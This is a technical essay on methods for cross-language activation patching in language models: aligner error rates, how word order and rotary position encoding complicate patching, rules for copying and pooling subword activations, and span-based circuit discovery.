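Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, compared aligners on hand-aligned sentences. These are the error rates, in per cent, for four languages paired with English:

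| Aligner | French | German | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giza++ | 5.9 | 20.6 | 35.1 | 48.0 |
| SimAlign | 7.5 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| OmniAlign | 2.7 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 29.6 |
| BinaryAlign | 1.9 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

BinaryAlign uses a separate model for each language pair, trained on hand-aligned sentences. Such training data explains part of the pattern in the table. Yang and colleagues had about 40,700 hand-aligned training sentences for Chinese and 653 for Japanese, so OmniAlign's low Chinese figure doesn't mean that Chinese is easy to align with English. None of the three aligners tested had trained on Hungarian, and their error rates for it were between 16.9 and 19.1 per cent. Those rates are probably a better guide to Turkish, which also builds words by adding suffixes, than any column in the table.

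Prompting a general-purpose language model to match the words can produce many errors. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, gave GPT-5.4-mini one worked example and asked it to align the words in paired sentences. Its error rate was 18.5 per cent for French and 62.8 per cent for Japanese. A larger model may do better.

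The words that matter most in a factual prompt are easier to align than these averages suggest. In *TransAlign*, Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) scored three aligners with and without stopwords, words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning. Leaving out stopwords lowered the error rates for English and Japanese from 43–46 per cent to 35–38 per cent. The error rate for a country's name should be lower still, but more than a third is high even for content words.

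Wrong links make languages look less alike than they are. Suppose a patch succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a correct link and 10 per cent of the time with a wrong one, in every language. If 3 per cent of the French links and 30 per cent of the Japanese links are wrong, the measured success rates are 78 and 59 per cent. Alignment errors cause this entire difference, which could be mistaken for an effect of linguistic distance.

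Missing links are preferable to false ones, because unlinked words are easy to count. Wastl and colleagues found that, with one encoder and on average over five language pairs, 86 per cent of Argmax links were correct and Argmax recovered 73 per cent of the sure links. For Itermax, the figures were 75 and 80 per cent.

### When the aligner assumes what patching should test

SimAlign links two words when a multilingual model gives them similar vectors. Patching is meant to test whether a multilingual model represents words in two languages interchangeably, so using SimAlign to align words for patching is partly circular. Other aligners have the same problem, since *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes many current aligners as relying on the similarity of token vectors.

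A bilingual reader can confirm that "France" corresponds to "Fransa", however the aligner found the link. The bias comes from the pairs that the aligner misses, because those are likely to be the pairs with dissimilar vectors, where patching would also fail. For example, if patching works for 90 per cent of 60 translated word pairs with similar vectors and 20 per cent of 40 pairs with dissimilar vectors, the true success rate is 62 per cent. If the aligner finds all 60 of the similar pairs but only 10 of the others, the measured rate is 80 per cent. Missing links therefore raise the measured rate, while false links lower it, and the two biases cancel only by luck.

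This problem is most serious when the aligner's vectors come from the model under study. Jalili Sabet and colleagues got their best alignments from layer 8 of two 12-layer models, with worse results in the first and last layers. If a researcher aligned words using a model's middle layers and then reported that patching worked best in those layers, part of that result would come from the alignment method.

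A separate aligner trained on translations is less of a worry. Wastl and colleagues compared three encoders and got the best results with LaBSE, which was trained on translation pairs. Its average error rate for sentences was 20.7 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for a newer and much larger encoder. Some of what LaBSE learned about correspondence comes from translators, independently of the model under study, though it may still fail on the same rare words as that model.

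Statistical aligners don't use multilingual vectors, so they are a useful check for circularity. They need a lot of translated text, but they aren't always worse than aligners that use such vectors. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), eflomal did better than SimAlign on Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy that SimAlign's underlying model had not been trained on. If patching succeeds about as often on pairs that only the statistical aligner finds as on pairs that both find, circularity probably doesn't explain the result.

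This is mostly advice for future work, because automatic alignment seems to be rare in published patching experiments. None of the cross-language experiments described so far used it to choose where to patch. Ravisankar and colleagues recast their tasks as multiple-choice questions to make the key positions match. Zhou and colleagues used SimAlign, but only to compare vectors. They averaged the subword vectors of each aligned word and measured how similar the resulting sets of vectors were between single-language models. The score was 0.36 for aligned words and 0.03 after shuffling. For vectors averaged over whole sentences, it was 0.70 and 0.15 after shuffling.

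### What the model has already read at the aligned word

Even a perfect alignment can pair vectors that differ for reasons unrelated to language. The two languages' word orders determine what the model has read by the time it reaches each word:

| Aligned words | Already read in English | Already read in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| France / Fransa'nın | The capital of | nothing |
| capital / başkenti | The | Fransa'nın |

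The vector from "France" may therefore already contain the answer when it is copied into the Turkish prompt, as it may with a Japanese one. If a researcher instead copies the vector at "sa" into an English prompt, in successive layers through the last, the model cannot look up the capital at that token. It has to do so later in the sentence, which may not be where it normally does so in English. Patching could then work well from English to Turkish and badly from Turkish to English. Word order alone could produce this difference, without any effect from the dominance of English in the training data.

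Matching "capital" with "başkenti" causes the opposite problem. The model has already read the country's name when it reaches "başkenti" in the Turkish prompt, but not when it reaches "capital" in the English one. Writing the English vector over the last token of "başkenti" therefore removes any information about Germany at that position. In the final layers, it also replaces the model's prediction, so the Turkish prompt would continue with whatever the model predicts after "The capital", perhaps "of" or "city". This failure doesn't show whether the two languages share a concept of a capital.

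Rewording the English prompt as "France's capital is" removes most of the mismatch. Where no such paraphrase exists, the researcher can measure the effect of word order within English by patching from "The capital of France is" into "Germany's capital is". If success drops about as much there as between English and Turkish, word order is enough to explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues didn't test how much word order contributed to the differences between their target languages.

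Using different relations in the source and target prompts shows whether the patched vector carried the country or the answer. Suppose the source prompt is "The official language of France is" and the correct completion of the Turkish target prompt is Germany's capital. If the patched run predicts "Paris", the vector carried the country. If it predicts "Fransızca" ("French"), the vector carried an answer the model had already computed.

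### Position information in a moved vector

In the France prompts, copying the vector of "France" to "sa" moves it from position 4 to position 2. The effect on the model's information about position depends on how the model encodes position and on which activation the researcher copies.

Most recent open models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding. Each attention layer computes a query $q$ for the token that receives information and a key $k$ for each token that may supply it. The model rotates both by angles proportional to their positions, $m$ and $n$, before comparing them:

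$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

Only the distance between the two tokens affects the result. The rotation happens inside the attention layer, so the residual stream contains no rotated vectors. If the researcher patches the residual stream at "sa", the next layer computes a key from the new vector and rotates it for position 2. The last prompt token, at position 7, is then five tokens away from the country, as it should be in the Turkish prompt.

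A key copied after the model has rotated it keeps the rotation for position 4, so attention from the last prompt token is computed as if the country were three tokens away, at the position of "nın". Attention heads that are sensitive to distance may then give it the wrong weight. This mistake is easy to make because software that stores keys to speed up text generation often stores them after rotation. Copying the key before rotation, or rotating it back by two positions, avoids the problem. Values, the vectors that attention passes on once it has set the weights, are not rotated and need no correction.

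Older models such as GPT-2 and the original BERT learn a separate vector $p_i$ for each position and add it to the token's own vector at the start:

$$h_i^{(0)} = e_i + p_i$$

Here the residual stream includes the position embedding, so a patch copies it too. The vector written to "sa" therefore contains $p_4$. Adding $p_2 - p_4$ corrects this exactly before the first layer. In later layers the correction is only approximate, because the model has already computed with the sum of the token and position embeddings.

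A rotary model can also encode some information about position indirectly. Many models give the first token of the input an unusually large vector that attracts attention from every position. When a Turkish, Japanese or Chinese prompt begins with the country's name, part of that name is the first token unless the tokenizer adds a special token in front. Patching over the first token can disrupt the whole run regardless of what the languages share, so the researcher should check for the special token before patching there.

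### Word order as a step in the model's own computation

A model that translates must read the word order of the input language and produce that of the output language. *Separating Syntax from Language* examines when the model determines the output order, without needing an alignment. Each prompt contains one worked example, the full source sentence, and a partial translation that stops where languages differ in word order. For instance, French would continue with the noun and Dutch with the adjective.

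The target prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and the source prompt for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch. Because the two differ in word order, output language and content, the next word shows which of the three the patch has changed. In Llama 3 8B the most probable word changed in steps:

| Layer patched | Most probable next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| below 14 | voiture ("car", French) | nothing |
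| 14 to 16 | verte ("green", French) | word order |
| 17 and 18 | groene ("green", Dutch) | word order, language |
| 19 and above | rode ("red", Dutch) | word order, language, content |

The paper doesn't name the token position it patches. The first row rules out patching every position, since doing so in an early layer would have turned the run into the Dutch one at once. Patching the last prompt token fits the results.

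"Verte" is French, and "green" occurs only in the target prompt, so the Dutch vector contributed only the expectation of an adjective. A researcher who counted only nouns would have recorded the patch at these layers as a failure.

The study covers noun phrases in eight languages, the order of verb and object in five, and modal verbs in four. The largest average rises in probability for noun phrases, with the layer in brackets, were:

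| Model | Order only | Order and language | Order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |

The three peaks came in this sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. In the ninth, Llama 3 on verbs and objects, order and language peaked in the same layer. But the evidence in the first column is weak. For mGPT, the effect was 0.00 in the other two constructions, so its peak layer there means little. With modal verbs, patching from Turkish into English or Chinese raised the reordered word by 0.12 in Aya Expanse and 0.10 in Llama 3, while patching into Turkish had no effect in either model. On 27 natural sentences, the largest order-only effect for mGPT was a decrease of 0.04.

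Other evidence from the same study suggests that the two larger models determine word order early. During a translation of "red apple" from German to French, the logit lens showed the English word "apple" ahead of "red" in the intermediate layers, so the French word order appeared before any French word did.

In each of these two models, one attention head had most of the influence on word order within the layer where the order switched. The researchers replaced that head's output with its average from prompts in another output language. Predictions shifted between noun and adjective when the two languages had different word orders and changed little when they had the same order, apart from an unexplained exception for German. The shift was small, as one might expect from a single head.

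This suggests that the same head performs the same function in several languages. However, its average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders, so comparing only those vectors would have missed the shared function that patching revealed.

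## Copying activations between words with different numbers of tokens

Word alignment can pair "France" with "Fransa", but it doesn't determine how to copy one vector into two positions, or two vectors into three. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Hungary" into "Hung" and "ary", with vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the researcher wants to copy them into "Almanya'nın başkenti" ("Germany's capital"), where the name is "Al", "man" and "ya". If the patch works, the Turkish run should predict Budapest instead of Berlin. These are the main options:

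| Rule | Al | man | ya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token to last token | unchanged | unchanged | $h_2$ |
| Average into the last token | unchanged | unchanged | average |
| Average into every token | average | average | average |
| From the right end | unchanged or masked | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| Repeating vectors | $h_1$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| Interpolating positions | $h_1$ | unchanged | $h_2$ |

Cross-language studies mostly use the first rule. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes a similar practice across interpretability research. Researchers avoid needing matched prompts by intervening at the last prompt token, or at a position that is easy to find in every prompt, such as the main verb or the last token of the subject. No published study appears to have tried all six rules on the same words, so the arguments for and against each are based mostly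 on how attention works and on related experiments.

### Copying from the right end

Copying last token to last token leaves "Al" and "man" in place, and it also loses anything the model stores only at "Hung". Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured how much of a name its last token holds. They trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a name from a single activation vector. Given the last token's vector from the best layer, Phi-2 reproduced about 64 per cent of names exactly. It did well on names that were frequent in training text, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. Last-to-last copying may therefore lose more of a rare name than of a common one, which would make languages with little training text appear to share less with other languages.

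Copying from the right end pairs "ary" with "ya" and "Hung" with "man", and leaves only "Al" unpatched. In the earlier invented example, the last prompt token's weights were 0.3 on "man" and 0.4 on "ya", and patching "ya" alone put the new capital ahead by 0.25. If the vector at "Hung" pushes towards Budapest with a strength of 0.2, copying both vectors increases the lead to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.46. When the source word is a single token, there is no such increase, because copying from the right end is then the same as patching the last token alone.

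In the opposite direction, from "Almanya" to "Hungary", the vector at "Al" has no matching position in the target word. Dropping it should have little effect in layers where the model has already combined the name's tokens at "ya", but in the first layers the patch may copy only part of the name.

Masking stops later tokens from attending to surplus target tokens, so the leftover information about Germany in the surplus tokens can't reach the later ones. But attention weights add up to 1, so masking a token also increases the weights on the others. If "Al" had a weight of 0.1, the others grow by a ninth. If "Al" is the first token of the prompt and has a weight of 0.6, as first tokens sometimes do, the others grow to two and a half times their size. This alone could change the model's answer, so a researcher who masks tokens should also run the target prompt with the same mask and no patch,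 and measure the patch's effect against that run.

### Repeating vectors and interpolating positions

Repeating source vectors fills every position in a longer target word. One way is to number the tokens from 0 and give target token $q$ the vector of source token $\lfloor qm/n \rfloor$, where $m$ and $n$ are the source and target token counts and the brackets mean rounding down. For "Hungary" into "Almanya" this gives $h_1, h_1, h_2$. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) matches prompts of different lengths by repeating or skipping vectors, and describes its scheme as arbitrary but effective in practice.

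Repetition replaces all of the target word's vectors in the patched layer, but it puts two copies of "Hung" side by side, which rarely occurs in ordinary text. In the early layers, attention heads that assemble words from subwords may combine the copies wrongly. Such a failure would result from the copying rule, even if both languages use the same heads.

The rounding rule has a worse fault when the target word has fewer tokens than the source word. To patch three tokens into two, it selects source tokens 0 and 1. For "Almanya", it would copy the activations at "Al" and "man" and skip "ya", the only token where the model has read the whole name. Patching from Turkish into English could then fail while the reverse direction works, and researchers might wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

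Interpolation avoids this by making the ends of the two spans correspond. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used it for English prompts that ask Qwen3-4B to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The prompts differ in length because amounts of money and periods of time take different numbers of tokens. The researchers first found anchors, positions that correspond in both prompts. These were section headings such as "SITUATION" and "TASK", the option labels, the amounts and times, and the two ends of the prompt. If two neighbouring anchors are at positions $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the source prompt and at $t_1$ and $t_2$ in the target prompt, a source position $p$ between them maps to the target position

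$$q = t_1 + (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{p - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

The researchers limited the result to valid positions.

Suppose the source span covers positions 10 to 12 and the target span covers positions 20 to 24. The first and last source tokens map to positions 20 and 24. The token at offset 1, position 11, is halfway along the source span, so it maps to 20 + ½ × 4 = 22. Positions 21 and 23 receive no source vector, so two of the five target positions keep their old vectors.

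A researcher can fill these gaps by applying the formula in reverse, from each target position to a source position. Position 21 then corresponds to 10.5 and position 23 to 11.5. These values have to be rounded, and how halves are rounded depends on the software. Python's rounding function turns 10.5 into 10 and 11.5 into 12, so the first and last vectors are each used twice and the middle one once. A researcher can instead mix the two neighbouring vectors equally, but this has the drawbacks of averaging.

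The formula fails for a one-token source span. If the span begins and ends at position 10, the fraction is 0/0, and limiting the result to valid positions doesn't fix this. The researcher needs a separate rule, such as copying the vector to position 24 or to all five positions. With a one-token target span, the formula sends every source vector to the same position, so a program that writes them one after another keeps only the last.

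These exceptions affect comparisons between languages because one-token names are common in English and less common in Turkish. If the program interpolates for some languages and uses the separate rule for others, the different rules may cause a difference in patching success.

Interpolation also assumes that positions the same fraction of the way through two spans correspond. That is reasonable for long stretches of text between fixed headings, but the middle of "Hungary" has no particular counterpart in "Almanya". Differences in word order can also break the assumption. If the two nouns are the anchors in "The capital of France is" and "Fransa'nın başkenti", the formula runs backwards through the Turkish prompt, from "başkenti" ("capital") at the end to "Fransa" ("France") at the start. It maps "of" to the correct ending, "nın", but only by coincidence, and it might match the wrong words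 in a sentence with more words between the nouns.

The English study offers little evidence about how well the mapping works. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, which can be matched between the two prompts without interpolation.

### Averaging the tokens of a word

Pooling turns the vectors of a word's $m$ tokens into one. The simpler pooling rules are all weighted sums:

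$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i h_i$$

For a word of three tokens, the weights are:

| Pooling rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Position-weighted | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Attention | learned | learned | learned |

In attention pooling, a trained query vector determines each token's weight. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) suggests that mean pooling is a poor choice for recognizing events because it weights every subword equally.

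If the researcher writes the average into "ya" alone, "Al" and "man" keep their original activations, as in last-to-last copying. Writing it into all three tokens replaces those activations but creates three identical vectors that each receive attention. Suppose one copy has a raw attention weight of 4 and the rest of the prompt has 6, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A single copy then receives 40 per cent of the attention, while three copies receive 12/18, or 67 per cent. The same vector therefore has more influence when the word is split into more tokens, which could make a language with more finely split words look as if it shares more with English than it does.

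Averaging also changes the vectors' length. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 10, (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their average is (5, 5), whose length is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. For $m$ vectors of length $r$ with a cosine similarity of $c$ between every two of them, the length of the average is

$$\|\bar h\| = r\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)c}{m}}$$

Averaging three perpendicular vectors of length 10 gives a vector of length 5.8. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead, the average has a length of 8.2. Averaging doesn't change the vector of a one-token word, so it shortens vectors most in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into the most tokens.

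In most current models, each block rescales a vector before using it, so the short vector may affect the next block's output much as a longer one would. But the block adds that output to the unscaled vector. An update of length 5, perpendicular to the vector, turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees and one of length 7.1 by 35 degrees. The copied content therefore fades faster if the researcher patches only one layer. Patching every later layer as well restores the content at each layer, so the loss of length should matter less.

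The usual remedy is to rescale the average to the typical length of the vectors that went into it:

$$\tilde h = \bar h \cdot \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|h_i\|}{\|\bar h\|}$$

Qian and Scherrer used this correction for vectors averaged over prompts, so that a failed patch could not be due to lost length. In another test, they removed part of a vector and found that restoring its length changed translation scores by no more than 0.15 points out of 100 at the three layers they report. This suggests that a vector's direction matters more than its length, at least when the loss of length is moderate.

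Rescaling does not correct the direction. In the example, it turns (5, 5) into about (7.1, 7.1), which has the right length but lies at 45 degrees to both original vectors. The model may never produce a vector like that at any token of a name, and later layers may not be able to use it. If the patch fails, the researcher can't tell whether the languages represent the country differently or whether later layers can't use the average in either language. Patching the same kind of average between two prompts in the target language would help separate these explanations.

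One very long vector can also dominate the average. Without a special start token, "Fran" is the first token of "Fransa'nın başkenti", and its vector could have a length of 500 while the vector at "sa" has a length of 10. If the two are perpendicular, their average points within about one degree of the "Fran" vector and keeps almost nothing of "sa". Scaling both vectors to the same length before averaging gives them equal influence, though the "Fran" vector still contains little about France.

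Vectors that are too long can cause a different error. Zhou and colleagues tried a more flexible mapping between their single-language models instead of a rotation, and it made the patched vectors too long. The probability of the new capital rose, but so did that of the old one, often by more. If they had scored only the rise for the new capital, many of these cases would have counted as successes.

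### Whether the average or the last token carries more

The best pooling rule depends on what information the researcher wants from the word. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared rules in nine languages with two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. For predicting grammatical features such as case and number, using the first subword worked worst and attention pooling worked best. For identifying parts of speech and names, a small recurrent network that read the subwords in order worked best. A researcher can't patch that network's output directly into the model, because it isn't a vector from the residual stream.

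Later comparisons of grammatical features favour the last token. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that the last token beat the first in 98 per cent of tasks. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reported 82.6 per cent accuracy with the last token and 75.3 per cent with the mean for mT5, and 82.9 and 76.4 per cent for ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. Many languages mark grammar at the ends of words, which may explain part of the advantage.

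The mean works better for other information. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found the mean more effective than the last token for building vectors that represent a language. A text's language is apparent throughout, while the last token may be a punctuation mark.

Morand and colleagues found advantages both to averaging a name's token vectors and to using only the last one. With vectors from Phi-2's embedding layer, where each token's vector is independent of its neighbours, the model reproduced 51 per cent of names from the average and 33 per cent from the last token. An average of such vectors contains all the pieces of a name but not their order, and the model wrote "ITALY" as "YALIT". The average also worked better for reproducing names in later layers. But when they trained a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector, averaging made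 the results worse. The average seems to preserve more of a name's spelling and less of the model's information about the thing named. A patching experiment on capitals depends on the second kind of information, so using averages could understate how much two languages share.

Averaging over tokens has another weakness in models that process text from left to right. The vector at "Fran" is computed before the model processes the rest of the word, and the average mixes it with the vector for the finished word. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) tested averaging on longer texts by giving Qwen3-14B image captions and measuring how well its vectors reproduced the similarities between the images. Averaging over the prompt's tokens was no better than using a single token near the end, but averaging over text the model generated did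 help. Only the result for prompt tokens is relevant to a name inside a prompt, and it gives little reason to prefer the average.

This objection doesn't apply to averages over several source prompts, such as those Saji and colleagues used, because each vector in the average comes from the end of a finished word.

In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can use a pooled vector. They reduced a whole instruction, such as "Given a country, return its capital", to one weighted sum of its token vectors from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote the sum to a placeholder token at layer 2. A small trained network computed the weights. Accuracy on new wordings of familiar tasks was 85.4 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the full instruction and 34.0 per cent for the placeholder alone. On new kinds of task,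 it was 63.0 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for the full instruction.

The weights matter a great deal. In a simpler version for capitals, weights that rose steadily from the first token to the last gave 56.4 per cent. Adding extra weight by hand to "capital", "city" and the final colon raised this to 85.1 per cent. The researchers gave the resulting vector a length of 100,000, so an unusual length doesn't necessarily prevent the model from using a vector. These results all concern instructions within one model. For research on sharing, fixed weights avoid a problem that trained weights create. If a network learns weights that make patches from Turkish into English succeed, the success may be partly due to its training.

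### Pooling and the measured similarity of languages

The similarity scores that Zhou and colleagues found for aligned words and whole sentences belong to a comparison of three pooling rules. The researchers gave translated sentences to pairs of single-language models and took one vector per sentence, or per aligned word, from each model. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tests whether both models arrange the sentences in the same way. The first step is to subtract each model's average vector from its sentence vectors. The dot products between all pairs of sentences then form a table $K$ for one model and a table $L$ for the other, and

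$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

If the English model places two sentences about football close together and far from one about cooking, and the French model does the same with their translations, CKA is high. Its maximum is 1. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled one side so that sentences no longer faced their translations. These are the averages over 36 pairs of languages in the last layer, for the FLORES collection of translated sentences:

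| Pooling rule | What each vector stands for | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | a sentence | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Word-aligned | a word, averaged over its subwords | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Position-weighted | a sentence, with later tokens counting more | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The first two rows compare different things, so they don't show that averaging over a sentence is better than averaging over a word. A sentence and its translation share a topic even if their individual words correspond loosely, and the word comparison also depends on the aligner's links. Both rows use averages, so neither shows how the last token of a word would have scored.

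The baselines also differ. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows with random data that uncorrected CKA rises when vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Because each sentence contains several words, the word comparison probably had far more samples than the sentence comparison, which may explain its much lower baseline.

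Position weighting appears to beat the plain mean by 0.06, but the gap is smaller in the paper's figures for individual language pairs. It is 0.01 for English and French (0.86 versus 0.85) and 0.02 for English and Chinese (0.82 versus 0.80). The individual figures for the mean also average 0.79 over all 36 pairs, not 0.72. This inconsistency makes the table weak evidence for preferring either rule.

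CKA is also purely correlational, since it involves no copying of activations into a model, and rotating the vectors does not change it. When Zhou and colleagues rotated one model's sentence vectors into the other's coordinates, the share whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation rose from 0.2 to 88.7 per cent, while CKA stayed at 0.713. A pooling rule could therefore give high CKA between a multilingual model's English and Turkish vectors even if copying one in place of the other fails.

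## Comparing effects by span or with positions ignored

When a researcher patches within each language separately, only the resulting tables of effects need aligning. For the France prompts, one table has five columns and the other has seven. Researchers either merge the columns into spans that both languages have or drop the columns and compare whole components.

### Adding up effects within labelled spans

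Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed the span method for English prompts of unequal length. They divide each prompt into spans labeled by role, and call the list of labels a schema. For example, "war" fills the subject span in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", while "Black Plague" fills it with more tokens in another prompt. The spans must cover the whole prompt and come in the same order every time, though a span may be empty.

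They measure edges, the connections between pairs of components. In GPT-2 small, one of their tasks gives about 590,000 edges per prompt, and in Llama 3 8B about 25.7 million, far too many to patch one by one. They therefore estimate each effect from a gradient. For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, the estimate is

$$g_x(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

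where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on prompt $x$, $z_u^*$ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ describes how the score $M$ responds to small changes in the input of $v$. For attention, which carries information between positions, they recompute a head's output with a single key, value or query from the contrasting prompt and estimate the effect of that change.

The next step merges tokens into spans. An edge between two spans, such as from "subject" to "last token", receives the sum of all the token-level edges between them, averaged over the $N$ prompts in the dataset:

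$$G(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\;\sum_{e \in E_x(a)} g_x(e)$$

Here $E_x(a)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that belong to the span-level edge $a$. The algorithm builds the circuit backwards from the prediction at the last token. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. At the end, it removes anything without a path back to the input. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate each span-level edge back into token-level edges and disable all other token-level edges.

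The three test tasks were continuing a range of years, working out which of two people received something, and linking a pronoun to a profession. Faithfulness was mainly measured by how often the circuit alone predicted the same next token as the full model. Circuits with positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. For the year task in GPT-2 small, circuits with positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Part of this advantage is built in, because a circuit without positions must include an edge at every position or at none.

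The choice of spans also affected the result. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schema for the year task from the prompts alone, it put all four digits of a year into one span. Small circuits were less faithful with this schema than with a human one that separated the first two digits from the last two. When Claude was also given a list of the tokens that most influenced the model's output, it separated the two pairs of digits, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared. A Turkish schema that treats "Fransa'nın" as one span could cause the same problem by merging the country with its genitive ending. Claude also assigned the tokens to spans, and its labels matched a human's for 81.5 to 100 per cent of spans, depending on the task. Those prompts were all in English, so for prompts in another language, a speaker of that language should check a sample of the labels.

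### Spans that change order in translation

For the France prompts, a schema by role might look like this:

| Span | English tokens | Turkish tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The, capital, of | baş, kent |
| Country | France | Fran, sa |
| Genitive ending | none | ', nın |
| Last prompt token | is | i |

The relation comes before the country in the English prompt and after it in the Turkish prompt, so the two can't share one schema in the sense of Haklay and colleagues. Haklay and colleagues had the same problem within English. In their task about two people, some prompts name the recipient first and others name the recipient second, so they had to split the prompts into two datasets, each with its own schema. Putting both names into one span would have allowed a single schema, but it would have mixed the effects of two people the model has to tell apart.

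Each language can likewise have its own schema, with results then compared by label. This works for any quantity measured at one span, such as the effect of a head's output at the country, but only partly for edges. Because attention is causal, information can pass from the relation to the country in English but only from the country to the relation in Turkish. Neither edge has a counterpart in the other language, but counting them as language-specific would be a mistake because the difference comes from word order, not the model. The edges from the country and from the relation to the last prompt token exist in both languages and can be compared. Rewording the English prompt as "France's capital is" puts the country first, so the country-to-relation edge can be compared too.

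### What is lost in a total over all positions

Summing effects over all positions makes token order irrelevant, but it can change which components seem important. If a head raises the right answer's score by 0.5 through one token and lowers it by 0.4 through another, cancellation leaves a total of 0.1, and the head looks negligible. The opposite error, overestimation, occurs when one component's many small effects add up to more than another's single large effect.

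Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation and overestimation matter by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small in three ways for the task about two people. The reference ranking summed absolute scores over positions and prompts. To expose cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that summed the signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. To expose overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that used only the largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data. The table gives the share of top edges on which the two rankings in each comparison disagreed.

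| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the most important edges therefore depends on the rule, several times as many as a change of data would explain. The rankings disagreed most about the top edges, which are the ones that studies of shared mechanisms usually compare. These figures don't show which ranking is best.

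The problem is probably worse between languages, because the number of positions differs too. Suppose one edge has an effect of 0.02 at every token and another has an effect of 0.12 at a single token. The first edge totals 0.10 over the five tokens of the English France prompt and ranks below the second. It totals 0.14 over the seven Turkish tokens and ranks above it, only because the tokenizer splits the Turkish text into more tokens. Cancellation can also differ between languages, and a map with one number per head, like those of Gidi and colleagues, can't show where it happened.

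### Sum, mean or maximum within a span

Comparing effects by span limits both errors but doesn't remove them, because a span of several tokens still needs a rule for combining their effects. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Greece" as one token but split the Turkish name, "Yunanistan", into "Yu", "nan", "ist" and "an". The table shows invented effects for three attention heads. Heads A and B act at the country's name, and head C acts at the last token of the prompt.

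| Head | Effect in English | Effects in Turkish | Turkish sum | Turkish mean | Turkish maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In English each span has one token, so every rule gives the order A, B, C. In Turkish the sum gives B, A, C, the mean gives C, B, A, and the maximum gives A, C, B. Head A does the same thing at the end of the name in both languages, yet in Turkish it ranks second, last or first depending on the rule.

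The mean is the hardest to defend here. It divides head A's effect by four because the tokenizer made four pieces, and it ranks head C first because the last prompt token is always a single token. A researcher who used it would conclude that the model relies less on the country's name in Turkish. The sum measures a head's total influence, but summing absolute values also adds up measurement noise, so heads with no real effect score higher in long spans. The maximum shows whether a head matters anywhere in the name, but it undervalues head B, whose influence is spread out. Noise also raises the maximum somewhat in longer spans, because four tokens give four chances of a large value.

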